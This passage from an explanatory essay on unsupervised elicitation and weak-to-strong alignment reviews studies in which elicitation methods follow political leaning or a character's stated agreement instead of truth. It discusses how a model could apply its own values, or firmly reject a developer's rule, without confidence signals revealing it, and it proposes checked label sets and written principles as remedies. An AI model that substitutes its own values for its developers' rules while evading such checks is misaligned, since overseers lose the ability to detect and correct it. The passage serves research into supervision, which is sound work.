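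A model's answers can also follow a familiar concept instead of the one the developer wanted. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used political statements labelled for both truth and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked which statements were true, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than truth. In another test, they added remarks to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points.

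Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions that have no factual answer. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, so a developer could not have used low confidence to detect that the model was applying its own values. The study covered prompts and linear probes on Llama base models but not fine-tuning or the confidence loss, although Canavan and colleagues note that weak-to-strong methods rest on similar ideas.

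*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model can be confidently wrong in the supervisor's blind spots. It proposes using variation in the strong model's confidence scores as an early warning. That may help with mistakes where the scores vary, but they would not vary if the model firmly rejected a rule.

A developer cannot work out whom to trust from unlabelled data alone, as the coin-toss example from *Accuracy Is Not Value* showed, but a small set of carefully checked labels can help. To protect a rule like the one about logging, the set must include programs to which the rule applies, and the person checking them must know the rule. A random sample of 20 of the 100 programs would include none of the three to which the rule applies about half the time.

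The developer can also write the rule down instead of leaving the student to infer it from labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* suggests giving the model a written principle and having it label which of two replies follows it better. In the logging example, the student would apply the company's rule by using its knowledge of code to judge whether a program writes customers' names to a log. People would still need to check that the model interprets the principle as they intended, and some preferences are easier to show in examples than to describe.
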